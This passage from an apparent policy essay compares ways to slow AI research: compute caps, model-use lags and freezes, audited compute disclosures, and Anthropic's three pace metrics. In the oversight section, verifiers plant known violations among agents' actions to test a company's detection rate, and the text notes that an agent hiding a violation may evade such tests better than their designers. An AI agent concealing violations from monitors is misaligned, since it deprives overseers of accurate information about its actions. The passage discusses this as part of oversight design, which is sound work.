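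Companies would keep a log of every job, including the chips, the model, the data and the person who ran it. In a longer version of the proposal, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* and published on its own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that such logs alone wouldn't be enough against a company determined to cheat. They believe further auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If this means six percentage points of all computing power, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows.

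In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants third-party auditors to check the reports, ideally with government support. He argues that nearly every restriction on AI research needs such checks, even one that doesn't mention compute, because a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. The same applies to a cap on loss, because auditors can only measure the loss of models they know about.

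Another option is to restrict which models a company may use for research. Under a six-month lag, for example, its researchers could use only AI models at least six months old. To enforce this, an auditor needs a reliable training date but no capability score. Under a freeze, researchers couldn't use any model above a chosen level of capability, so enforcement would require measuring that level, with all the difficulties that involves. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider compute caps about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag or freeze has longer-lasting benefits.

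### Anthropic's three measures of pace

Anthropic has published three measurements of its own development: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. It presents them as information for the public, and they would work differently if used to cap development.

AI's share of the research is the most relevant of the three to self-improvement, but it would make a poor limit. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude only if it starts from a broad prompt, so a manager could reduce the measured share by telling researchers to split each broad prompt into five narrow ones, even though Claude would do as much of the work as before. Companies also measure automation in different ways, so an outside verifier would have to rate a random sample of each company's work by the same rules.

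Oversight works better as a minimum than as a maximum, and could be the kind of milestone Pachocki wants companies to reach before they cross a limit. Companies could easily inflate the share of agents' actions that somebody reviews, since a reviewer can approve a thousand actions in an afternoon. A verifier could instead plant known violations among the agents' actions and count how many the company catches. If it catches 45 out of 50, its true detection rate is probably between 79% and 96%. Even this test may overstate how many real violations the company catches, because an agent trying to hide a violation may do so better than the test's designer.

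Compute allocation is the easiest of the three to check independently, for the same reasons that make it attractive as a cap. Anthropic's published breakdown is a voluntary version of the disclosures Lifland proposes. It could become the basis for a limit once companies agree on the categories and outsiders check the logs.

Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several independent organisations monitor measures like these from inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators. METR has tried something similar at Anthropic, but couldn't publish most of its key evidence.

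A limit can work even if the evidence of compliance is confidential, because only the verdict on whether each company has complied needs to be published. But each company will keep to the limit only if it believes its rivals are doing the same, and since it can't see their evidence, it would have to trust the auditor. This is a reason to have one body, independent of all the companies, inspect them all by the same method.
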